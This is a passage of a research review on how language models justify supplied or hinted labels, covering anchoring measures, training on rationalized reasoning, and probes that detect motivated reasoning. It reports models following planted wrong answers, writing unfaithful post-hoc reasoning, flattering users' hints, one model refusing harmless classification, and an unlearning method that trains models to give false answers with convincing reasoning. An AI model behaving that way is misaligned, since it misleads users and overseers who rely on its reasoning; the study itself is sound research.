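TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃|),

where p and q are the human and model probabilities for the three labels. It gives the share of the vote that would have to move for the two distributions to match. If people split 60/35/5 and the model 40/40/20, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20, or 20 votes in 100. The table also shows *distance correlation*, which measures how closely the model's distributions vary with the human ones across all the pairs. Its maximum is 1.

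| Comments shown to the model | Llama 3 70B, distance | Llama 3 70B, correlation | GPT-4o, distance | GPT-4o, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.689 | 0.289 | 0.703 |
| Human explanations and labels | 0.269 | 0.771 | 0.223 | 0.769 |
| Model explanations, label-free | 0.310 | 0.744 | 0.275 | 0.752 |
| Model explanations, guided by four expert labels | 0.266 | 0.760 | 0.226 | 0.761 |

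Given the same four expert labels, the models' own explanations worked about as well as the experts'. GPT-4o still put about 23 votes in 100 in the wrong place, and Llama about 27. When no human labels guided the selection of explanations, Llama's distributions correlated better with the human ones than they did without explanations, but were further from them on average. A third model, Mixtral, did worse on both measures with label-free explanations than with none.

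The human labels account for part of the success, because the comments show how many annotators chose each one. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the human explanations with ones written for other pairs with the same labels, the results got much worse, so an explanation also had to be about the pair being labelled to help.

The explanation did not have to be good, though. An annotator checked 1,581 of Llama's explanations for 100 pairs, asking whether each described the sentences accurately and added relevant information in support of a reasonable label. The researchers then replaced human explanations with either the accepted or the rejected ones. The rejected explanations gave the best results on most measures, but the differences were small, with distances of 0.271 to 0.273 for the rejected explanations and 0.274 for the accepted ones.

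Chen and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations helped because they were more varied. The accepted and rejected explanations could also differ in their labels as well as their quality, which also complicates the comparison. When the annotator accepted an explanation but thought it supported a different label, the researchers changed its label to match, while rejected explanations kept their original labels.

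These results provide little evidence about whether any single justification is sound. Even a weak argument can improve the estimate if it moves the model's probabilities closer to how often people choose each label. If only two people in 100 choose "contradiction", a clever argument for that label can make the estimate worse.

### Taking reasons from the model's own deliberation

Some of the same researchers later criticised this way of producing explanations in *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They point out that asking a model to explain a given label may lead it to invent reasons for implausible options. The method also treats each label separately, so the model never has to compare them.

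Their alternative gives the model the options but no label to justify. A reasoning model works through the question and chooses an answer, and a second step extracts the statements for or against each option from its reasoning. In one example, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, and the question is whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. DeepSeek-R1 chose "accomplished", but it had earlier written that passing might take away Ash's anxiety, which is a reason for "relieved".

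Reasons extracted from a model's written reasoning show how it weighed the options in that text, which a list of arguments for one label does not. The model that extracted the reasons sometimes paraphrased the reasoning or added to it, so the researchers matched each statement to the closest passage in the original text. On a small sample of NLI reasoning, this raised the similarity to a human annotator's extractions from 0.68 to 0.81.

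They also question whether a model should have to match exact vote shares. For 15 pairs that appear in four NLI datasets, two datasets had identical label probabilities in 2.2 percent of comparisons but the same label ranking in 43.3 percent. On NLI and two sets of commonsense questions, explanations extracted from the reasoning helped models match human rankings better than directly generated explanations did. Supporting statements helped more than opposing ones.

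### Reasons for calling a text toxic

Toxicity labels depend on people's values as well as on how they read the text. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) draw on informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, which accepts that both sides of an issue can have sound reasoning. They therefore tested whether a model's reasons were consistent with one another, not whether its label was correct.

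Four models read 1,024 texts from each of five datasets, decided whether each text was toxic and listed their reasons. In fresh sessions, the researchers then stated the model's chosen label as a fact, showed some or all of its reasons and asked whether any additional reason was required. These later prompts are closer to the supplied-label task, although the label had come from the same model.

The tests use a simple rule. Suppose a text is toxic if it contains a slur, a threat or a personal attack:

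toxic = slur OR threat OR attack

non-toxic = no slur AND no threat AND no attack

Any one of the three reasons is then enough to make the text toxic, so a model shown a single reason for its "toxic" label should reply that no more are needed. A "non-toxic" label requires every reason, because without "no threat", for example, the text could still contain a threat. A model shown all but one of its reasons for that label should reply that another is needed.

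The table gives the percentage of replies that met each standard and the percentage that did not answer the question. Each range covers the five datasets.

| Model | One reason called sufficient for "toxic" | Missing reason called necessary for "non-toxic" | Irrelevant replies, sufficiency test | Irrelevant replies, necessity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1–3 | 5–7 | 60–75 | 75–91 |
| Llama 8B | 73–81 | 12–28 | 0–1 | 26–40 |
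| Llama 70B | 8–30 | 1–9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0 | 44–73 | 51–61 | 27–56 |

Ministral's high necessity figures probably do not reflect an understanding of the rule. It tended to reply that more reasons were needed whatever the label was, which is right in one test and wrong in the other. The necessity figures also rest on fewer texts, because most texts were toxic. On one dataset, Ministral's figure came from only two texts.

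Llama 70B always answered the question but rarely gave the answer the rule required. When given its full list of reasons and asked whether the text itself supplied any more, it called the list sufficient in 89 to 98 percent of cases. It usually called the list insufficient when given only one reason and sufficient when given all but one. Its answers may have depended more on the number of reasons than on which label they supported.

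Llama 8B often called a reason sufficient and then supplied more anyway. Mothilal and colleagues account for this in a score:

reason sufficiency = w × C × (1 − I)

Here w is 1 if the model calls the reason sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it calls the reason insufficient. C is the model's confidence in its decision, calculated from its token probabilities, and I measures how new the additional reasons are and how confident the model is in them. For Llama 8B, w × C averaged 0.606 and I averaged 0.425, so the score would be about 0.606 × (1 − 0.425) = 0.35. The reported average was 0.363 because the researchers calculated the score for each case before averaging.

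The irrelevant replies usually repeated the label and gave more reasons. In one example, Ministral had labelled as non-toxic a text claiming that the notion of science as a male endeavour is scientifically sound. When asked whether another reason was needed, it repeated that the text was not toxic and added that the text did not imply that women were incapable of science. People may disagree about whether the claim is toxic, but they can check this reason against the text, and many would find that it understates what the text implies.

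Llama 8B also declined to explain about 3 percent of the texts, replying that the prompt promoted harm, although the prompt only asked whether a text was toxic. A count of objections to supplied labels would need to exclude such refusals, because they are about the topic and not the label.

The rule is open to dispute. Mothilal and colleagues chose a low threshold for toxicity because they consider it safer. Someone with a higher threshold could reasonably say that a rude tone is enough only when combined with a personal attack. A model that requires a second reason might be applying that standard. A higher threshold wouldn't justify replies that ignored the question, or a model that rates one reason as sufficient and then adds more as if it were not.

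### When the explanation and the label conflict

Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, supplied wrong labels on purpose to train models to detect hate speech. They gave each model a post with its gold label and asked why the label applied, then did the same with every other label. They describe this as exploiting the models' sycophancy, their tendency to go along with the user. They then trained the models to prefer the explanation for the gold label over the explanation for each other label. With three possible labels, 100 posts provide 200 pairs of explanations.

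The training usually helped. On HateXplain, a set of posts labelled "hate", "offensive" or "normal", Llama 8B's macro-F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.64 with 256 posts per label. Wrong justifications can therefore be useful training data if the model is trained to avoid them.

Contested labels are a problem for this method because it treats every label except the gold one as wrong. One post in HateXplain contains a homophobic slur and has the gold label "hate". Two of the trained models chose "offensive" and explained that the slur was rude, hurtful and insulting. After further training, both chose "hate" and explained that the slur demeaned people because of their sexual orientation. Both explanations describe the post fairly, and the dataset's definitions of both labels cover insults. The definition of "hate" fits better because it specifically mentions attacks on a group. But where annotators are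 split, this method would train a model to reject a reasonable justification.

The models did not always use the label they were given, even when it was the gold label. The researchers asked two trained models to explain the gold labels of 384 posts and had to discard 42 posts because the labels in the replies did not agree. The researchers attribute this to habits from earlier training. The same habits could lead a model to correct a wrong label, but when people disagree about the label, a different one might only reflect another reasonable opinion.

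Other conflicts are errors regardless of one's values. In these examples, the models, Llama and T5, chose the labels themselves. Llama explained that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then concluded that it was "Normal". T5 argued that a post was "Not Hate", then wrote that it did not meet the criteria for "Not Hate", but gave it that label anyway. Another post joked that a border wall should keep out merpeople too. Llama described it as ironic but labelled it "Threatening", although "Irony" was an option.

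GPT-4o-mini compared the explanations with the chosen labels and judged that more than 96 percent of the explanations supported their labels and 0.4 to 3.6 percent contradicted them. Its judgements agreed closely with those of a researcher who checked 150 cases. But the trained Llama model's macro-F1 was only 0.60 to 0.69 on the three tasks, so many explanations must have supported labels that differed from the gold ones. A consistency check would catch the post that Llama called both hateful and "Normal", but it would pass a coherent explanation whether the label was wrong or contested.

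## How strongly the supplied answer steers the text

A consistency check compares a finished explanation with its label, but it cannot show how much of the text the model wrote because it had seen the label. This dependence on the label is called anchoring. It matters most when the text will train another model, and developers of such training data have done much of the work on measuring it.

### Writing reasoning from the answer key

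A developer who has only questions and answers can let a model attempt each question and keep the attempts that succeed. This produces no training text for questions the model never gets right. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, filled the gap with a step they called *rationalization*. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

1. The model reads each question after a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer.
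2. The researchers keep the rationales that end in the gold answer.
3. For the remaining questions, they mark the gold answer in the prompt, as in "(b) grocery cart (CORRECT)", and ask again.
4. They remove the mark and train the original model on both sets of rationales, as if it had reached every answer unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy was 68.8 percent without the third step and 72.5 percent with it. The difference was small on school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 10.1 percent without the step and 10.7 percent with it. There, the step supplied rationales for only 0.5 percent of the training questions.

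Keeping only rationales that end in the gold answer is a weak check on the reasoning when the prompt contains that answer, because the model can copy it. The check is imperfect even without the answer in the prompt, since a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales with correct answers that stated only that the answer must have a certain property and that one option has it, so that option is correct. When they sampled more varied attempts instead of supplying the answer, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models performed worse. More generally, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that reasoning that produced an answer can look the same as reasoning invented afterwards to fit it.

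The model trained on such text, called the *student*, also faces a mismatch. The text came from P(R | Q, A), where the answer is supplied, but the student will have to work from P(R | Q), with only the question. Text written with the answer known can leave out dead ends, and a student trained only on text that does so sees no examples of backtracking. Peng and colleagues argue that students learn a direct, confident style from this text, which fails when they don't know the answer in advance.

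### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues measure the dependence on the answer in three ways. *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's own vocabulary that appears in the text:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) × min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) × n_A(w)

The sums run over the content words that appear in the answer but not in the question. n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the number of times word w occurs in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight.

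*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much easier the next token is to predict when the answer is visible. It uses *entropy*, H, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates:

A_traj = average over positions of [H(next token | Q, text so far) − H(next token | Q, A, text so far)]

In practice the researchers took this average over five points in each text, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through.

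*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how far the finished text makes the answer recoverable. Let ℓ be the average log probability per token of the answer, in bits. Then

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

with values below 0 counted as 0. A score of 1 would mean that anyone who had read the text could predict the answer with certainty.

Suppose the supplied answer for the bus-stop pair is "Contradiction: she is stationary", and the model's text uses "stationary" but never "contradiction". The figures in this example are invented.

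- If "contradiction" has a weight of 6 and "stationary" a weight of 4, lexical anchoring is 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.40.
- After the words "The woman is", a model that cannot see the answer gives "waiting" a probability of 0.5, and "going" and "standing" 0.25 each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. With the answer visible, "waiting" and "standing" have 0.5 each, and the entropy is 1 bit. The fall is 0.5. If the falls at the other four points are 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, trajectory anchoring is 1.0 / 5 = 0.20.
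- If the answer's tokens average −3.0 bits given the question and −1.2 bits after the text, probabilistic anchoring is (−1.2 + 3.0) / 3.0 = 0.60.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues tested an obvious way to reduce anchoring, which is to forbid the model from mentioning the answer. They used 10,000 queries from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, wrote a polished answer to each query. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote reasoning that led to that answer. The prompt presented the answer to this smaller model as its own solution. The answers were whole replies, not short labels, and nobody had made them wrong on purpose.

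One version of the prompt forbade the model from revealing or hinting at the solution. A harsher version added that the "Almighty Ruler" would severely punish any leak. The table shows scores rescaled from 0 to 100, with the low end set by reasoning that the model wrote without seeing an answer.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
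| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The prompts that told the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of answer words in the text, but they also made the choice of each next token depend more on the answer. A developer who checked only for leaked words would have wrongly concluded that the answer was influencing the text less.

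Peng and colleagues compare this with a finding from psychology. People told not to think of a white bear think of it more, supposedly because they have to keep checking for it. A model told to hide an answer might likewise have to keep track of what it must not write.

The researchers call this an untested hypothesis, and their results are reason for caution. With a slightly larger model, Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain instruction and to 50.4 with the threats. An earlier version of the study used a different middle measure and reported a similar increase, but the increase largely disappeared when the researchers compared the scores with reasoning written without the answer. They dropped that measure, partly because it depended heavily on the length of the text. The hypothesis predicts that a model told to hide the answer attends more to it and represents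 it more clearly in its activations, but the researchers left testing this for later work.

A simpler explanation is that trajectory anchoring may rise without any monitoring when the text hides the answer. The score compares two predictions that both use the text so far. If that text has already stated the answer, seeing the answer separately adds little, so entropy falls only slightly. It can fall more when the text hides the answer. Six of the ten methods in the appendix fit this pattern exactly, with higher trajectory anchoring the less the finished text reveals. The other four, including the skeleton method, do not fit, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

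### Planning the steps without the results

The skeleton method in the last row of the table gives the model something other than the supplied answer to follow. The model first writes a numbered plan. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description that must leave out results ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning for each step.

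For the bus-stop pair, a skeleton might be:

1. Planning: state what the label requires.
2. Inference: compare what the woman is doing in the two sentences.
3. Evaluation: check whether both could be true at once.

All three anchoring scores fell, but the model is still given the answer in both stages and almost always argues towards it. An automatic judge found that 98.9 percent of the texts aimed at the same kind of reply as the supplied answer, compared with 99.6 percent under the neutral prompt. This high agreement is a sign of quality in training data, but if the supplied answer were wrong, it would mean that the skeleton had not stopped the model from justifying that answer.

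Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how much information about the answer can pass through the skeleton. For a skeleton of n steps it is

n × log₂ 8 + Σ εᵢ bits,

where log₂ 8 = 3 is the most that a choice among eight tags can carry, and εᵢ is whatever leaks through the description of step i. A six-step skeleton could therefore carry 18 bits in its tags alone. That is little compared with a long reply, but a choice among three NLI labels needs only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The limit therefore offers no protection when the answer is a short label. It also doesn't cover the second stage, where the model can use the answer directly.

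### What the students learned

For the training experiment, a large Qwen model wrote reasoning for 100,000 queries and answers under each prompt, and the researchers trained much smaller models on the results. In another variant, they first trained the large model to write skeletons and reasoning. The table gives the scores of the smaller model with 8 billion parameters. ArenaHard has difficult user requests, MultiChallenge has long conversations, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

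| Training text | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

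Students trained on the skeleton texts scored higher than students trained on the texts that hid the answer, by about 10 points at most. For example, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 59.2 on AIME after training on the trained writer's skeleton texts and 49.2 after training on text written under threats, a difference of three problems on a 30-problem test.

Part of the trained writer's advantage may not come from anchoring. The researchers trained the writer on reasoning from Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, so the writer's students also learned indirectly from Qwen3-Max. The prompted skeleton avoids this problem and still beat the neutral prompt by 5.5 points on ArenaHard. Trajectory anchoring alone also predicts the results poorly. Text that hid the answer had more trajectory anchoring than neutral text, but it produced slightly better scores on ArenaHard and worse ones on MultiChallenge.

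Every version of the training made the 8-billion-parameter student worse at competition mathematics (AIME). Peng and colleagues attribute this to both the visible answers and the lack of similar problems in the training data. In a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, they also trained students on ordinary reasoning written without access to an answer. These students scored 45.2, compared with 44.0 for students trained on neutral text written with the answer and 48.2 for those trained on prompted skeletons. They did not run this comparison on AIME, so it is unknown how much of the collapse there came from visible answers.

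### Swapping the answer

A more direct test of steering is to change the supplied answer and see whether the model's conclusion changes too. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Student, Many Teachers*, using teacher models from another kind of training. In that training, the student writes its own text, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, and the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's. The student and teacher start from the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

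One teacher had the gold answer in its context. Another was *prompt-tuned*, meaning the researchers trained a few hundred vectors to place before each question and left the model itself unchanged. This second teacher was not given the answer to the current question.

For the test, the researchers replaced the gold answer in the first teacher's context with a random wrong one and had the teacher write out a solution. The *follow-rate* is the share of solutions that end on the planted answer. A teacher that ignores the planted answer will still land on it sometimes, by making an ordinary mistake. With accuracy a and C options, the expected rate is

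(1 − a) / (C − 1).

The prompt-tuned teacher answered 52.7 percent of the four-option science questions correctly, so chance would give (1 − 0.527) / 3 = 15.8 percent.

| Teacher | Science, 44 questions: follow-rate (%) | Chance (%) | Biology, 40 questions: follow-rate (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in context | 59.1 | 13.3 | 62.5 | 14.0 |
| Prompt-tuned | 15.9 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 14.0 |

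The teacher with an answer in its context followed the wrong answer 3.7 times as often as the prompt-tuned teacher in science and 5 times as often in biology. With so few questions, each of its rates could be off by about 15 points, but the gaps between the two teachers are much larger.

The prompt-tuned teacher never saw the wrong answers, so it could match them only by chance, and its low rate doesn't show that it had learned to resist them. Compared with its own chance level, the other teacher's follow-rate shows strong steering, although about two in five of its solutions ended on a different answer. This teacher still had to write out a final answer, so it was free to depart from the planted one, unlike a model instructed to defend a label.

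The students' scores differed even more than the teachers'. Before training, the student model averaged 21.2 percent across science, biology, mathematics and the use of software tools. It averaged 22.6 percent after training with the teacher that saw the answer, and 53.9 percent after training with the prompt-tuned teacher. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that a teacher which justifies a given answer passes on a bad habit to its student.

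But the two teachers differed in training as well as in access to the answer. The prompt-tuned teacher had trained on hundreds or thousands of worked examples for each task, so it had more to teach. The other teacher's most probable tokens were already nearly the same as the student's, which left the student little to learn. With Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as the base model instead, the averages were closer, at 42.4 and 49.6, and in mathematics the teacher that saw the answer did slightly better (62.0 against 61.4).

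Some of the prompt-tuned teacher's own training text was also reasoning written from gold answers. The biology and tool-use data came without real explanations, and students of teachers trained on bare answers had reduced their reasoning to restating the answer. Ma and colleagues therefore gave a larger Qwen model the questions with their gold answers and had it write the derivations. On biology, the prompt-tuned teacher's student improved by 30 points, from 32 to 62, so reasoning written from a known answer can evidently be useful training text.

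### When the answer key is wrong

All these methods treat the gold answer as correct, which is risky when a question is ambiguous. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA, which asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the gold answer is the train station. If a model gives the sensible answer "airport", their procedure marks it wrong, then gives the model "train station" as the correct answer and has it explain why.

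Wrong gold labels are therefore more common in the rationalization step than in the dataset as a whole. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong gold answers, and the model can solve 80 percent of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled questions. It fails 190 of the 950 correctly labelled questions, and these go on to rationalization. So do at least 40 of the 50 mislabelled ones, because the model's right answer doesn't match the key. Wrong labels make up 5 percent of the dataset but at least 40 of 230, or 17 percent, of the questions on which the model must justify a supplied answer. A stronger model would raise this share, because its answers would match the key more often on correctly labelled questions and less often on mislabelled ones.

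In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when reference reasoning is partly wrong. Their artificial problems required a series of decisions, and each hard problem contained four hard decisions. Hard decisions came in eight types, and the reference reasoning was always wrong about three of these types.

A learner trained directly on the references levelled off at 12.8 percent accuracy on hard problems, about what one would expect from faithful copying. If the four decisions are independent draws from the eight types, the reference gets all of them right with probability (5/8)⁴, or about 15 percent. Another learner saw the full reference, including the final answer, throughout training. It learned to read off the answer, and its accuracy fell to the chance level of 1 percent when the reference was removed.

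The paper's own method reached 99.5 percent. It reveals the reference piece by piece after failed attempts, and keeps a guided solution only if it scores better than every unguided attempt. The learner then trains on that solution without the hint. On average, only 7.4 guided solutions per run passed this filter, but they were enough because the same decisions recurred in other problems. Without the filter, the result was about as bad as copying the references.

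The filter worked because the simulation always scored final answers correctly, even when the reference's reasoning was wrong. If the gold answer were wrong, the filter would reject sound solutions and keep those that supported that answer.

A prompt can at least discourage a model from making up facts. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a teacher model rewrites a student's failed reasoning so that it leads to the supplied answer. The prompt describes that answer as "a checking hint, not evidence", forbids inventing facts to justify it, and limits the teacher to the documents provided. These instructions are sensible, but the prompt also requires the teacher to output only the reasoning and never mention the supplied answer, so the teacher has no permitted way to report that the documents contradict the answer.

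### When the text should depend on the answer

Anchoring is a fault in training data because the student will not have the answer, but it is needed when a person already has a label and asks why it is right. A model that wrote the same text for "contradiction" as for "neutral" would show no anchoring and would have failed at this task. Wang and colleagues' contrastive decoding deliberately increased anchoring to make justifications less vacuous.

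More dependence on the answer can help even for training data. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a separate model to reconstruct a small Qwen model's reasoning from a question and its answer. At first this "inverse" model tended to ignore the answer, probably because an answer is much shorter than the reasoning. Korman then penalized the model unless it assigned a clearly higher probability to reasoning that had led to right answers than to reasoning that had led to wrong ones.

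The inverse model then wrote reasoning for new problems, and Korman kept a text only if the original model reached the right answer after reading it. One task was Countdown, where the solver combines four numbers to reach a target. On problems that the original model solved at most a quarter of the time, training on these texts raised its success rate from 8 to 19 percent. Further reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 23 percent but needed new attempts at every step.

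Countdown suits this method unusually well because its answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals most of the solution, and a program can verify it. The gains were smaller in school mathematics, where the answer is a single number. Korman also notes that a text that only repeats the answer would pass the filter.

The inverse model was also a good checker. From several attempts at a Countdown problem, Korman chose the one whose reasoning was most probable under this model, given the attempt's answer. This picked a correct answer 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for taking the most common answer. A close fit between reasoning and answer was therefore a sign of correctness here, but the inverse model had been trained on examples of both right and wrong answers, and an ordinary model asked to defend a label has had no such training.

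The three anchoring scores behave oddly on short labels. If the question lists "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" as options, lexical anchoring is always zero, because it excludes words already in the question. Probabilistic anchoring has the same weakness as the scores affected by label leakage. With the invented probabilities from the earlier bus-stop example, the vacuous justification of "contradiction" scores 0.98 and the specific argument 0.93, so the vacuous text looks more anchored. The sound justification of "neutral" scores 0.68.

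Trajectory anchoring is more promising, because it follows the text as the model writes it. One could supply each of the three labels for the same pair and compare the scores. If the model would have written much the same text about "neutral" without seeing the label, but depended on the label at every step to argue for "contradiction", that would suggest it favours "neutral". Peng and colleagues did not test this, but they did swap the visible answer for another and have the model write its reasoning again. On a scale where 1 means that the two texts share no word sequence, the change was 0.81 with the neutral prompt and 0.80 with skeletons. Two texts for the same answer would differ too, but the skeleton evidently did little to keep the wording stable when the answer changed.

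### False answers on purpose

Some developers want a model to argue for a false answer. Nghiem and colleagues used justifications of wrong hate-speech labels as examples for a model to avoid, whereas *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) uses arguments for false answers as examples to imitate. Its aim is *unlearning*, the removal of private or copyrighted information from a trained model. Deleting a fact from a reasoning model's final answer isn't enough, because the fact may still appear in the steps before it.

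Suppose a model has to forget where a person lives. It first invents a different town, then works backwards to write reasoning that leads to that town without mentioning the real one. Training makes the model prefer this text to its current reasoning and answer. The process then repeats with newly sampled replies, so each round targets what the model still reveals about the real town.

Li and colleagues chose false answers over refusals because a consistent "I don't know" can reveal which facts someone has removed. The model writes the false reasoning itself, so the reasoning matches its usual style, which makes training more stable. But it also gives a user who asks about the person a wrong town with a coherent argument for it, and the user can't tell this from the model's honest answers by the wording.

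## What happens inside the model

A model's internal activity may reveal that an answer is false even when the wording does not. In the bus stop example, a model could argue that the woman cannot be standing still and going to work at once while still internally representing "neutral" as the right label. It could also have stopped representing the right label, or never worked it out, and the justification might read the same.

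The experiments closest to this question gave models a hint or a false description, fixed the verdict in advance, or altered the model's internal activity. None told a model to defend a label, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when someone does.

### Probes, steering vectors and ablations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and updates the list in a series of layers before it predicts the next token. Components called *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers can read the activations or change them.

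A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a supplied label is wrong. Researchers usually score it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe achieved an AUC above 0.98 at detecting errors that researchers had inserted into multi-step reasoning, but it did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

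A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. Adding it may change the answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction in its activations. Researchers also can't always steer a model with information they can read from its activations. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe could detect failures in Llama-3.1-8B, but 29 steering set-ups barely changed the model's accuracy.

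An *ablation* removes one component's contribution, often by replacing its output with an average. If a behaviour then disappears, the model needed that component for the behaviour on those inputs. This does not prove what the component does, because removing it also changes the input to later components. Patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) similarly warns that, in general, researchers can't use the effect of one such replacement to describe the rest of the circuit.

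### Detecting that a hint changed the answer

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to detect *motivated reasoning*, in which a model argues for a hinted answer it would not otherwise have given. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, CommonsenseQA, AQuA (algebra) and ARC-Challenge (science). Each model answered every question first without a hint, then once with a hint towards each option.

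The hints took three forms. One was a claim that an expert had indicated the answer, and another was a metadata tag marking an option as correct. The third put the answer in an earlier reply by the model, after which the user asked it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. The third form is the most similar to supplying a label, and it changed answers most often, though the model could still give a different final answer.

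Mirtaheri and Belkin classed a reply as *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *aligned* if it would have chosen that option anyway, and *resistant* if it kept its own answer instead. They excluded replies that openly mentioned the expert or the metadata, then trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning and from its end.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated replies from the other two kinds with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82. Motivated and aligned replies are harder to tell apart by reading, because both end on the hinted option. At telling these two apart, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the hint, all of the reasoning and the answer. Probes at the end of the reasoning did clearly better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and better by a smaller margin for Llama. The comparison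 somewhat favours the probes, because they had trained on thousands of examples of the task and GPT-5-nano had only a description of it.

The probes detected motivated reasoning rather than false answers. The hints pointed to every option, including the correct one, so some motivated replies must have moved from a wrong answer to the right one. A probe might also pick up the model's uncertainty, since a hint is probably more likely to change the answer when the model is uncertain. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the motivated reasoning.

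Researchers trained probes on models' activations to identify the answer option that a hint had suggested. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, a probe on a middle layer was right 99 percent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the chance level of 25 percent midway through and rose to 95 percent near the end, although the text never mentioned the hint. Probes could often recover the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so finding a supplied label in the activations doesn't mean the model has accepted it.

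### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In 2025, researchers traced a case of motivated reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude could not compute this cosine directly. Internally, it combined the suggested 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 to get 4 / 5 = 0.8, which it then wrote as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.

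The researchers then suppressed the internal features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model computed the correct value whatever the user suggested. The tracing did not show why the model relied on the hint in the harder case, but it did show how a model can produce a false step without suppressing the truth, because the model had no correct cosine to suppress.

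A hint can also change how a justification is worded. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Scruples, a collection of ethical dilemmas with judgements from an online community. The prompt suggested that each story's author was in the wrong, a label that is often contested. The suggestion lowered agreement with the community's judgement from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers found the suggestion openly acknowledged in only 4 of 500 Gemma replies and 113 of 500 DeepSeek replies.

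To locate the suggestion's influence, researchers kept a reply fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion, much as trajectory anchoring does with a supplied answer. They then trained a small module to reproduce the difference by editing the model's activations. The most important edits were often at the words of the question and at filler such as line breaks, indents and punctuation.

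Patching these positions in the original model confirmed that they carried a substantial part of the influence. In one example, Im and colleagues patched Gemma's activations to counteract the suggestion, which had effects that checking only for a changed verdict would miss. The model became more likely to write that it would "determine", rather than "choose", whether the author was in the wrong, and to describe the author's response to an apology as "guilt" instead of "suspicious".

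### Answers that precede the reasoning

A model may choose an answer before it writes any reasons. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, an ICML 2026 paper on multiple-choice questions, reports that models from three families encode an estimate of each answer choice's correctness along a *correctness direction* in their activations, at the last few tokens of the choice and the delimiter after it. Steering along this direction made a model switch answers and produce made-up reasoning to support the new one. This post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

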